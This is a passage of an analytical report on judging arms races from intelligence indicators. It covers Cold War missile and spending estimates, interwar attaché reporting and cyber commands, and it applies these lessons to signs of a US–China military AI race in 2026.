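Even the last figure was too high. According to a 1963 estimate since published by the State Department, the Soviets deployed the SS-6 on just four launchers, all at one site. The February 1960 forecast was therefore at least 35 times too high for the SS-6, the missile that had caused the alarm. The disagreements among the agencies did not help much either. In *National Intelligence Estimate*, as published by the State Department, the dissenters expected a number towards the high end of the range, and everyone thought more than 200 was unlikely.

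The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) includes a briefing note that Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, dictated in February 1961. Kent was confident about the Soviet missile's range and design because American stations monitored the test flights. The evidence on production and deployment was so poor that his staff "would prefer to pass over it completely" and give no numbers. They estimated the numbers anyway because military planners needed them.

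Without direct evidence, analysts estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build and how many they would find useful, and assumed a smooth build-up. The analysts knew they had no firm evidence of launch sites outside the test range, but they decided this did not mean there were none, because the Soviet Union was vast and secretive. In April 1960 an interagency working group of analysts reported that the test range was the only operational ICBM site. This contradicted the official estimate, but the estimate stayed substantially unchanged until after the November election.

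The analysts were right that failing to find something proves little when nobody can search the place where it might be, though it becomes better evidence as the search covers more ground. Gresham, writing for Warfare History Network, largely credits Corona, the first American photographic spy satellites, for more believable estimates. By September 1961 the agencies had concluded that Soviet leaders decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome SS-6s and wait for better missiles.

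The 1963 estimate put the number of operational Soviet ICBM launchers at 105 to 120, most of them for newer missiles, with many more under construction. Anyone who said in 1957 that the Soviet Union was building an intercontinental missile force was right, but the force arrived years later than expected and with different missiles.

### Pricing the Soviet armed forces

Counting weapons does not show how much of its economy a country is giving up for them. Moscow published one defence figure a year, which the CIA dismissed as false, so the agency built its own estimates from the ground up. Analysts listed the troops, weapons, construction and other activities they could identify in a given year. They multiplied each quantity by a price and added up the results:

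total spending = (quantity₁ × price₁) + (quantity₂ × price₂) + …

They did this in two currencies. The dollar total was what the United States would have had to pay to reproduce the Soviet effort at American prices. It allowed a rough comparison of the two militaries, although it exaggerated the cost of things that were cheap in the Soviet Union, such as conscripts. For 1983 the agency put the Soviet total at $235 billion, compared with American spending of $204 billion. The ruble total used Soviet prices and was better suited to comparison with Soviet gross national product (GNP), the value of everything the economy produced in a year.

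Soviet weapons prices were secret, and in 1976 the CIA found that it had badly underestimated them. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* gives the figures before and after the revision, in constant 1970 prices.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1970 | 29 billion rubles | 40–50 billion rubles |
| Spending in 1975 | 34 billion rubles | 55–60 billion rubles |
| Yearly growth | 3 percent | 4–5 percent |
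| Share of GNP | Under 8 percent | 11–13 percent |

Critics at the time called the revision a doubling, although on these figures the estimate of 1975 spending rose by 60 to 75 percent. About nine-tenths of the increase came from better information on prices and costs, and hardly any from finding more weapons. If analysts have counted 1,000 tanks at 100,000 rubles each and learn that a tank really costs 175,000, their estimate rises from 100 million rubles to 175 million, even though the number of tanks is unchanged.

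The revision therefore showed that Soviet leaders were giving up much more for their forces than Washington had thought, and that their arms factories were less efficient, but it gave no reason to think the forces were stronger. An analyst could have suspected this earlier from what the CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* calls the "GNP paradox". The Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one and supported military programs at least as large, so defence was unlikely to take a similar share of both. If the United States spent 6 percent of its GNP on defence, an economy half the size would need about 12 percent to match it. This check is rough because the two countries' prices differed so much, but the result is close to the revised figure.

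The CIA then failed to notice that Soviet spending on new weapons had levelled off after 1975, and its analysts kept reporting that total defence spending was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year. As late as April 1981, a study that drew on more than 40 research projects concluded that spending would have to keep rising through the 1980s to support all the programs under way. A review the next year suggested that growth might even speed up in response to the West. The agency announced the correction in 1983. According to the CIA account, senior officials there and at the Pentagon strongly resisted it because President Reagan's own military build-up was gathering momentum.

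Averages over long periods can hide a slowdown like this. The CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* gave average growth of 4 to 5 percent for 1967 to 1977. If spending had grown by 5 percent for eight years and then by 2 percent for two, the average would still have been 4.4 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reported that by 1986 the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency had agreed that the slowdown began in 1974, and it put recent growth at about 2 percent a year. Defence still took a growing share of GNP because the rest of the economy was growing more slowly. An analyst who looked only at that share would have thought the Soviet effort was speeding up.

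Nobody has fully explained the plateau. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, suggested that Soviet leaders may have found the threat manageable and their existing purchases sufficient. According to an unpublished CIA draft, the slower growth had probably been in the five-year plan from the start. That would fit Gray's view that Soviet programs were driven largely by their own plans.

### How much weight each indicator can bear

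Public multi-year commitments have been the most reliable sign that a build-up is under way. Britain could learn from Germany's Navy Laws which ships Germany intended to build and when it meant to start them, and Germany did build a large fleet. The laws were much less useful for predicting when the ships would be ready. An analyst should treat the official delivery date for a program of record as closer to the earliest likely date than to the most likely one, and check how late the same buyer's previous programs were. In a secretive country, the absence of a public program is weak evidence that no build-up is happening. A new way of fighting may also appear in military journals and experiments before it has a budget line.

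Counts of finished hardware were good evidence once analysts could see it. U-2 photographs settled the number of Bisons, and satellites largely settled the number of missile launchers. The worst errors came from treating capacity as output, because a shipyard that could build eight ships a year may have orders, money or armour for only four. Purchases of materials, such as Krupp's nickel, have the same problem. An analyst who entered Maven's contract ceiling as spending would repeat Slade's mistake.

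Spending totals help analysts judge how much a country is sacrificing, but they depend heavily on prices and are slow to show a change of direction. The CIA took about seven years to report that Soviet weapons purchases had stopped growing. Analysts should record quantities and prices separately, so that a correction to one does not look like a change in the other.

None of these indicators was very good at showing that one side was reacting to the other. The best evidence came from the British prime minister's reason for the four extra ships and from Wilson's changes to the B-52 goal. American analysts mostly assumed that the Soviets were reacting, and the plateau after 1975 suggests that the analysts assumed too much.

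These cases are famous partly because the alarms were false, so they probably exaggerate how often analysts overestimate a rival. The mistake over Soviet prices was an underestimate. The forecasts that failed worst all combined a true observation about the present, such as an early contract or a successful missile test, with a guess about the speed of production. An analyst can limit the damage by writing down that guess and a date for checking it. The 1956 bomber forecast included figures for mid-1957, and by May of that year they were far enough off to cast doubt on the predicted 800 bombers.

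## Doctrine, exercises and new units as early signs

Officers often spend years writing about a new way of fighting, arguing over it and trying it out before it gets a budget line, and they do some of this in public. In *Uncovering Ways of War* (2002), Thomas Mahnken, a scholar of military strategy, studied how well American intelligence read these early signs abroad between 1918 and 1941. Germany, Japan and Britain were then developing tank forces, aircraft carriers and other weapons that would matter greatly in the next war. To follow this work, the United States relied heavily on attachés, officers posted to its embassies to observe foreign forces.

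### From speculation to implementation

Mahnken divides military innovation into three phases, which often overlap. In *speculation*, officers look for new ways to solve a military problem or to use a new technology. In *experimentation*, the force tries the idea out, and in *implementation* it reorganizes around it. The process can take decades. *Innovating for Great Power Competition* (Mahnken, Montgomery and Hacker, 2023) describes what an outsider may see in each phase and gives examples of ideas that got no further.

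| Phase | Visible signs | An idea that failed there |
|---|---|---|
| Speculation | Books, journal articles, speeches, groups that study recent wars | Flying jeeps for the nuclear battlefield, which nobody could build |
| Experimentation | War games, manoeuvres, trial units | Early British and American mechanized forces, which both armies disbanded despite considerable success |
| Implementation | Permanent units, manuals, new career paths, changes in what military colleges teach | The US Army's Pentomic divisions of the 1950s |

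The Pentomic division is the most awkward of these cases for an analyst. The Army reorganized its divisions to spread out and survive nuclear attack, but the equipment of the time did not let commanders communicate with the scattered units. A foreign observer would have seen real units and a real change of doctrine, and could easily have concluded that the Army had learned to fight a nuclear war.

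Mahnken and colleagues suggest questions that help to tell serious work from show, such as whether the force tests its idea against an opponent that fights as a real rival would, whether senior leaders accept cuts elsewhere to make room for it, and whether the force discards any of its old missions. They also ask whether the adversary changes its behaviour in response. Of their questions, this one comes closest to a test for a race, since a military can pass through all the phases without any rival reacting.

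### What the attachés noticed

Britain was the easiest country to follow. Its Experimental Mechanized Force held manoeuvres in 1927 that foreigners could watch, and Dwight Davis, the American secretary of war, was impressed enough to order a similar force at home. Britain soon disbanded its force, but a British colonel wrote the army's first manual to discuss armoured warfare, and in November 1933 the army authorized a permanent tank brigade. An analyst who took the disbanding as the end of British interest in armoured forces would have been wrong. The American force was a direct response to the British one, but the US Army was copying a good idea, not racing Britain.

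The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having tanks, so in the 1920s its army studied them in secret, partly at a school in the Soviet Union. American officers saw few signs of German speculation about armoured warfare and only fragments of the experiments, but by the outbreak of war they understood German ideas on the subject accurately. *A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years* (Forest, 2003), a review of Mahnken's book, attributes this to talented attachés and their close relationships with German officers. The same attachés did much worse on German air doctrine and on the ballistic and cruise missiles that Germany later fired at London.

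Mahnken argues that intelligence services watch established weapons more closely than they search for new ones, and pay most attention to weapons already proven in combat. They also find it easier to recognize an innovation when their own forces are exploring the same idea. The US Army, for example, was interested in tanks but had almost no missile program. If this still holds, American analysts should be quick to spot a Chinese version of Maven but slow to notice a use of AI that the Pentagon has rejected or never considered.

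According to *Role of US Army*, a history published by the CIA, the army also sent its attachés abroad with almost no training beyond codes and basic finances, and many officers thought the job was a career dead end. Mahnken still judges the attachés' record better than earlier historians had claimed. But his nine cases are all real innovations, so they can show how often observers missed something but not how often they would have raised a false alarm.

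How well analysts can read these signs depends heavily on access, as American intelligence on Japan shows. In the 1920s the American naval attaché could write to the Japanese Navy Ministry and ask how many aircraft it had. *Blinded by the Rising Sun?* (Pyke, 2016) describes a reply in which the ministry said of its reserve airmen that "it is difficult to express it in figures". The attaché asked for a meeting and learned that there were none. This openness disappeared after Japan went to war with China in 1937, and American assessments of Japanese aircraft and tactics became much less accurate. Pyke thinks secrecy mattered more than American racism, which earlier historians often blamed. In Pyke's account, secrecy left analysts relying on old impressions and on *mirror imaging*, the assumption that a rival does things the way one's own side does.

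Sometimes there was no doctrine to find. Japanese escorts laid smokescreens to hide their aircraft carriers from passing American destroyers, but even a clear view would not have revealed how Japan planned to use the carriers, because its officers were still arguing about it. The navy did not combine its carriers into one fleet until April 1941, eight months before that fleet attacked Pearl Harbor. An attaché's 1939 report that Japan had no settled carrier doctrine would have been correct at the time but badly out of date two years later.

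### The torpedo that nobody believed in

Japan began experimenting with oxygen-fuelled torpedoes in 1924 and put one, the Type 93, into service in 1935. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) gives its range as up to 22 nautical miles, whereas American ships typically fired their torpedoes from within five. The Type 93 also left very little wake, so a crew might not see it coming.

In March 1937 the American naval attaché and an assistant visited Japan's main torpedo school. Their hosts told them that no recent innovation had been successful enough to adopt, and that a torpedo wider than 21 inches would be too cumbersome for a destroyer, although Japanese destroyers had carried 24-inch torpedoes since the 1920s. The subject seemed to unsettle the hosts, who hurried the visitors off to look at a 21-inch torpedo. Pyke finds that the Americans accepted these claims without hesitation because they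 fitted what the Americans already thought.

By April 1940 so many sources were describing larger torpedoes that the attaché urged Washington to take the reports seriously. That year an informant also approached the attaché in Tokyo with details of the Type 93. Naval intelligence considered the source impeccable and passed the report to the Bureau of Ordnance, the office responsible for American torpedoes. Cox says the bureau dismissed it, believing that Japan could not have built a better torpedo than America's and that compressed oxygen was too dangerous to use. The US Navy had tried oxygen and given up. Naval intelligence did not acknowledge even the torpedo's 24-inch size until April 1943.

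Japanese exercises gave the Americans a fairly good idea of how Japan meant to fight. Attachés reported in 1934 and 1935 that the Japanese fleet trained hard for night attacks, far more than the US Navy did. On the 1937 visit, the attaché learned that cadets fired practice torpedoes from destroyers at sea instead of from barges. A navy that trains this hard to fire torpedoes at night probably has some confidence in them, but nobody in Washington seems to have drawn that conclusion. At the Battle of Savo Island in August 1942, a Japanese force sank four Allied heavy cruisers in a night attack, killing 1,023 people.

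Pyke argues that, despite this failure, American assessments of Japan's industry were accurate throughout, including the judgement that Japan could not win a long war, and that this accuracy mattered more in the end. Industry was easier for the attachés to assess, because a country cannot hide its steel production as easily as the diameter of a torpedo.

### Two Soviet programs with almost no public doctrine

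In 1948 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb by mid-1953, and by mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the test within days, but a CIA memorandum dated 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

Soviet military journals hardly discussed how to fight a nuclear war until after Stalin's death in 1953, about four years after the Soviets had the bomb, so published doctrine would not have given early warning. Soviet purchases were a better clue. Henry Lowenhaupt, who investigated the Soviet nuclear program for the CIA, described in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* (1967) how a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany was making unusually pure calcium, which the Soviets needed to produce uranium metal. The shipments were good evidence that a program existed,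 but like Krupp's nickel they could not show when it would succeed.

The Soviet biological weapons program was even harder to detect. Moscow signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then expanded its program, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products. American officials became suspicious after anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments understood the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. By then the program employed tens of thousands of people.

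Mahnken's phases work best for weapons that many ordinary units have to learn to use, because it is hard to train a whole army in secret. A few scientists and specialized units can develop a bomb or a pathogen without public manoeuvres. AI could fit either pattern. If every battalion gets an AI planning assistant, somebody will have to write instructions and run courses. But a government project to build one very powerful model could be much more like developing a bomb, so a lack of doctrine would be very weak evidence that no such project existed.

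### Cyber commands

Military hacking units are the closest precedent for AI, since they also depend mainly on software and skilled people. Their public history is a poor guide to what they could do. Security researchers discovered Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, in June 2010, and later found a version that had been circulating since 2007. It is usually attributed to the United States and Israel. An analyst might have treated the launch of US Cyber Command as the first sign of implementation, but the command began work only in May 2010, when somebody was already using a sophisticated cyber weapon.

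Anthony Craig and Brandon Valeriano tried to measure this kind of competition in *Conceptualising Cyber Arms Races* (2016). They defined a cyber arms race as a competitive and faster than normal increase in two rivals' cyber capabilities, and applied the definition to the United States and Iran, and to North and South Korea. Since nobody can count cyber weapons, they used substitutes such as reported spending and personnel numbers, and compared growth in these with the history of attacks between the rivals. They concluded that both pairs were in cyber arms races.

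The order of events makes this plausible, especially for Iran, which had just suffered a major attack. But the proxies are weak. Published cyber budgets cover both protection against ordinary criminals and preparations for war, and like AI budgets, they started from a very low base. For North Korea, outsiders depend on estimates from its rival, South Korea, whose defence ministry put the North's cyber force at 6,000 in January 2015, about twice an earlier figure. The force may have doubled, South Korean intelligence may have improved, or the ministry may have been counting more kinds of staff. Even an accurate headcount would not show whether those people could break into a well-defended network.

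New commands have the same weakness. Max Smeets notes in *No Shortcuts* (2022) that more than forty states had publicly set up some kind of military cyber command, and argues that few of them understood how much time and money an effective one takes. The United States was among the most serious, yet it did not declare all 133 of its planned cyber teams fully operational until May 2018, eight years after its command opened.

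Each new cyber command is also weaker evidence of a race because so many countries created one, and some were probably copying others. Reorganizations can inflate a count of new units. China put much of its military cyber work into a new Strategic Support Force at the end of 2015, then abolished that force in April 2024 and created a separate Cyberspace Force. An analyst counting new units would record two Chinese build-ups, although the second may have been mostly a change in who reported to whom.

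### What the PLA writes about AI

Chinese military writing has given useful warning before. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, spent years developing a ballistic missile that could hit a moving aircraft carrier. *China's Anti-Access Strategy in Historical and Theoretical Perspective* (Mahnken, 2011) traces the missile's development in phases. Chinese analysts had written more than 50 commentaries related to the Pershing II, an American missile with a warhead that could manoeuvre towards its target. Chinese interest appears to have grown after the United States sent two carrier groups to the Taiwan crisis of 1995–96. In 2004 the PLA's own press published a handbook for missile commanders that described five ways to use ballistic missiles against carrier groups. Technical articles and tests were further signs of the missile's development, and by 2009 American naval intelligence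 thought it was close to operational.

In this case, doctrine came before the finished weapon, the reverse of the order Probasco described for American programs of record. There is also evidence that China was reacting to American carriers. The United States had already given up the Pershing II under a treaty with the Soviet Union, so in studying that missile China was imitating it, not racing to build more of them.

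The PLA uses the term *intelligentization* for modernizing its forces with AI and related technologies. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and in 2020 the Communist Party made intelligentization one of its goals for modernizing the military. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) found that PLA strategists were closely following American plans for military AI and were also struck by AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a world-class Go player in 2016. Their writing therefore fits a reactive race and a commercial boom about equally well.

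Most of this writing belongs to the speculation phase. An essay about intelligentized war commits the PLA to very little, and an ambitious officer may write one because the leadership likes the subject. A handbook like the one from 2004, with instructions for commanders on using a particular system against a particular target, would be much stronger evidence.

Chinese experts have also published their doubts. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles in which experts worry about poor military data, weak sensors and networks, and inadequate testing. Some doubt that commanders could trust AI systems. These complaints are more informative than the slogans, because an expert gains less from admitting a weakness, but experts can still have motives for complaining. The PLA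 has long used public self-criticism to push its officers, as with the "five incapables", a slogan about commanders who cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions. A researcher who complains about a lack of data may also want money to collect it.

An analyst should be careful in interpreting such doubts. A complaint about testing suggests that somebody is trying to build something that needs a test, so it may be a sign of movement from speculation to experimentation. The articles are also more than two years older than the AI models available in December 2026. Better models would solve some of the problems they describe, such as sorting through messy data, but not a shortage of sensors.

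### AI in exercises

In August 2020, a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced American fighter pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organized by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The following June, the PLA's newspaper reported that an AI opponent had beaten one of its own pilots in a simulator. Because the gap is only ten months, the Chinese developers had probably begun before the American contest rather than in response to it. Both events belong to the early part of experimentation, since a simulator gives the program clean information about its opponent's position that real sensors do not provide.

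Chinese researchers have also tested an AI system in the role of a senior commander. The *South China Morning Post* reported in June 2024 that a team at the PLA's Joint Operations College was using the system in computer war games and confined it to the laboratory. This is more ambitious than using AI in a dogfight, but the PLA could run such games for years without letting any program command real troops. Giving a program that authority would be hard to reconcile with the party's control of the army.

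Public exercises can be even weaker evidence. In May 2024, during a joint exercise with Cambodia, China displayed robot dogs carrying rifles. The pictures were good evidence that the PLA wanted people to see armed robots, much as the Soviet Union wanted people to see the bombers it flew past the reviewing stand in 1955. They were not evidence of AI, because an operator can steer such a robot by remote control.

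The best American example is Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began in 2020 and used to develop Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a CSET study by Probasco, describes how soldiers used the software, engineers changed it, and the corps tried again a few months later. The corps estimated that about 20 people could now do targeting work that had taken roughly 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps was judging its own project, and a real enemy would jam its communications and feed it false targets. But another unit could check the corps's claim about performance, and the repeated changes are a better sign than any single demonstration. Maven has since spread through the forces, which puts it well into implementation.

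Hegseth's threat to review exercises that lack AI makes AI use in later exercises harder to interpret, because a commander can comply by having a chatbot draft the daily report. AI use would be a more convincing sign if the opposing force tried to deceive the AI and the unit kept using the tool after the exercise.

### A strategy and a promised command

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 falls between the phases. It carries more weight than most of the Chinese writing because it is an order, but it is not doctrine, because it tells the forces to adopt AI quickly without explaining how they should fight with it. It set up seven projects with aggressive timelines. One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology developers to try out new ways of fighting with and against AI, which is experimentation. Another, GenAI.mil, gives the department's staff access to commercial models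 and is closer to implementation. But Swarm Forge could produce demonstrations that no service adopts, and millions of people could have GenAI.mil accounts that they rarely open.

*这次，美防长没点名中国* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) relaying a *South China Morning Post* report, says that Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. An officer of four-star rank, the highest in peacetime, is to lead the command, which is to exist by 1 October 2027. It is part of Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's plan to speed up its work on drones and autonomous warfare. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is asking Congress for roughly $50 billion to go from thousands of autonomous weapons to millions.

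A permanent command is a sign of implementation, but this one is still only a promise. The promise is somewhat more credible because the command would take up a four-star post, and in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the services to cut at least a fifth of those. The command's predecessor, the Biden administration's Replicator initiative, set out in August 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but by most accounts it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline.

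The command is also weak evidence that the United States is reacting to China's AI. Hegseth did not name China, but he justified the spending by citing a near-equal rival whose build-up might be unprecedented. But 凤凰网 also quotes him as saying that Project Agincourt had been the administration's final goal since its first day in office. If so, no Chinese move in 2026 prompted it. The Pentagon introduced Replicator to counter China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. If the new command has the same purpose, it is a response to China, but not necessarily to Chinese AI.

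The command may not involve much AI. People can fly a million drones by hand, and a command that only buys and distributes them would still meet Hegseth's deadline. To see whether it does more, an analyst could check whether it gets its own trained units or only borrows existing ones, whether officers can make a career in it, and whether it publishes rules for machines that choose their own targets. If it develops at the pace of Cyber Command, some of those answers will not be available until the 2030s.

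## What changes when the capability is software

The methods that worked best in earlier arms races relied on a fairly steady relationship between what a country bought and what it could do. That relationship is much weaker for software. A navy has to pay for more destroyers and wait years to get them, but an army may be able to double the number of people using an AI model just by having an administrator open more accounts.

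### How capability grows without a purchase

The CIA estimated the cost of the Soviet armed forces by multiplying quantities by prices. Once a company has trained a model, however, another copy costs almost nothing, so the quantity can rise sharply with little change in spending. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, had 80,000 users when it launched in December 2025 and 1.5 million six months later, according to Constantin's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026). In September, Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported a further rise. These counts may not all measure the same thing, but no shipyard has ever increased its output 25-fold in nine months. Running a model takes chips and electricity, so heavy use still raises someone's costs, but under a flat-fee licence the supplier bears them.

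The AI model inside a system can also change after troops have started using it. In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic, which wanted contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved to other companies' models by September, and that Maven had switched months before. He also said that Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence because his department was fighting Anthropic in court. Maven kept its name and its users when its model changed, so an analyst who followed only its funding could easily have missed the switch. Hegseth's strategy for the Department of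 War would make such changes routine by having program managers buy systems whose parts they can replace "at commercial velocity".

An *open-weight model* may have no supplier to ask, because anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run them on their own machines. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), investigating jointly with the House's China committee, found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy but that much of this use was hard to track. If Congress, which can demand records, has trouble finding Chinese models inside American companies, a foreign analyst has little hope of counting the models on a PLA network.

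An army can gain even from a model it never possesses. In *distillation*, developers train one model on the answers of another. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, carried in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in this way. The evidence came from the researchers' publications rather than their purchases.

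General-purpose models also weaken one of the better tests of motive: whether a purchase makes sense only against a particular rival. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a single system, built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, that could translate, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. McFaul and Bresnick quote the request in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. A clerk and an intelligence officer could both use that system, and the tender does not show who would use it more. American contracts may also become less informative, because Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include standard "any lawful use" wording, which lets the same licence cover both payroll and targeting.

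### Who pays for the models

During the Cold War, government contracts paid for technologies such as GPS and the internet, and civilians got them later. Chatham House says this pattern has almost completely reversed, with companies leading and armed forces struggling to use what companies produce. China's position is similar. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Pentagon's annual study of the Chinese military credited China's commercial and academic sectors with narrowing the gap in language models, and McFaul and Bresnick believe that companies, not the government, are building China's most capable models.

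Four technology companies expect to spend about 250 times as much on capital goods in 2026 as the federal government obligates on identifiable AI contracts in a year. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on data centres, chips and other capital goods, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined total at $720–740 billion. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counts $7.2 billion obligated on identifiable federal AI contracts over about two and a half years, or roughly $2.9 billion a year.

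Neither number is exact. The companies' total covers the whole world and includes things like Amazon's warehouses, while the federal count includes only contracts with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the description. Even if the government were spending ten times as much, the companies would still be outspending it by 25 times. Microsoft recently cut its planned spending by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering capacity, and that cut is larger than a year of the federal contracts.

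Military demand is therefore far too small to explain the boom, but the Pentagon can benefit from it. Hegseth's strategy says the department will draw on the "hundreds of billions" private companies are investing.

A military purchase can still show that a particular unit wants to use AI, and sometimes what for. It is weak evidence of how good the model is or how many people will eventually have access to it.

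### What outsiders can still see

Software "leaves nothing to weigh or count", according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, but the computing power behind it and some of the human work around it leave measurable traces. The timings in this table are rough, and the last column shows which of the three AI races each sign bears on.

| Sign | When it appears | How easy it is to hide | Which contest it bears on |
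|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and power | Often a year or more before the models trained on it | Buildings are hard to hide, their use is easy | Companies, government push |
| Scarce staff | Months or years before results | Fairly easy | Government push, some adoption |
| Connection to classified networks | Shortly before regular use, but often public much later | Easy | Military adoption |
| Test ranges | Months or years before fielding | Hard for drones, easy for software | Military adoption |
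| Data labelling | A year or so before a specialized tool | Fairly easy | Military adoption |
| Integration work | Weeks or months after a model's release | Fairly easy, if the buyer restricts the tender | Military adoption |
| Early-access agreements | Before the model's release, if anyone announces them | Easy | Government push, some adoption |
| Research that stops appearing | Months or years before results | The silence is hard to hide, the reason is easy | Government push, companies |

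A large data centre needs land, cooling and a lot of electricity, so satellite images and local planning records can usually reveal it before it trains any models. They don't show whether its servers are doing commercial or military work, though records of chip purchases help a little. Compute is a much better indicator of who can train a leading model than of who can use one, because a military unit can run a smaller downloaded model on a single server.

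*Integration* means connecting a model to an organization's own data, software and equipment, and it is the main reason the use of free models still shows up in procurement records. An army can download DeepSeek's model without telling anyone, but it may well need a contractor to connect the model to its maps and radios. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of PLA procurement documents from six months of 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The PLA had already sought models from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, in October 2024 for an office network where it could adapt them, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

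Integration contracts could become less common as armies get better at integration. Once a command has built a standard connection, it can plug in the next model without hiring anyone. An analyst who saw fewer of these contracts in 2028 might wrongly conclude that the command had lost interest.

Labelling is most useful for learning what a specialized tool is for. To train software to recognize landing ships, somebody has to mark them in thousands of images. In September 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency announced a labelling program worth up to about $700 million, which is good evidence that it wanted better image recognition. General-purpose models need much less labelling from the buyer, so the absence of a labelling program means little. The absence of a visible test range can also mean little, because although a drone swarm needs open ground or sea, a range for practising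 cyberattacks can be a room of servers. Outsiders know about one such range, which was to use DeepSeek, only because a PLA unit in Anhui published a notice for it in March 2025.

Outsiders usually learn about classified networks from officials or a court. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes, which became the basis for tools now on its classified networks. The deals were public immediately, but the paperwork was obtained only after a lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) published it fourteen months after the deals were made public, with many passages blacked out.

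### Staff, silence and early access

These signs are most useful for judging whether a government is running or planning its own push for the most advanced AI, which is hardest to tell from purchases. Few people know how to train a leading model, so a government project would probably have to recruit some of them from companies. In his strategy, Hegseth ordered the use of special hiring and pay powers and demanded plans for recruiting AI staff within 60 days. This is evidence that the Pentagon wants more AI specialists, but most would presumably help it use models, not train them. A dozen well-known researchers leaving their companies without naming a new employer would be a stronger sign of a secret project.

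Restrictions on staff can also be a sign. In March 2025, the news site The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely. Somebody evidently thought these employees knew valuable secrets, but the secrets could have been commercial.

The most famous case of drawing conclusions from a lack of publications dates from 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped carrying work on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and urged Stalin to start a bomb project. The inference worked because physicists had published freely until then and had little commercial reason to stop. AI companies have plenty of commercial reasons to withhold their work. In 2023 OpenAI withheld the size and design of GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety, so an analyst would learn very little from further silence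 by American companies.

Chinese companies still release strong open-weight models, so it would be more informative if several stopped at about the same time. Even then, they might have stopped for commercial reasons. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that China was spreading these models as a deliberate strategy and had already started to turn their popularity into revenue. An analyst would want to know whether the companies were still selling access to their new models. If they were, they had probably stopped giving the models away so they could charge for them. If the models disappeared from the market altogether, a government order would be a much better explanation.

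Early-access agreements let a government examine a model before the public can use it. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to major new models before release, with safety testing as the stated purpose. To an outside observer, such testing looks much like giving the armed forces a head start, and the terms may not be public. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the White House and the companies were working on secret safety measures. An agreement would be better evidence of a military purpose if the model went to officials at a combatant command, or if the armed forces first used it within days of its release.

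China may use less formal arrangements. According to IANS, the House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that there was a channel between the unit and the company, but they did not say what the visitors discussed. The unit could have been seeking early access to a model or negotiating a discount.

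### Having a model and fighting with it

When a company releases a strong open-weight model, any army with suitable servers can have it the same day. To use it in combat, the army has to approve it for the networks that carry orders and sensor data, get that data into a usable form, and teach staff when the model is likely to be wrong. The system also has to keep working when an enemy jams the connection, or else the unit needs another way to do the job.

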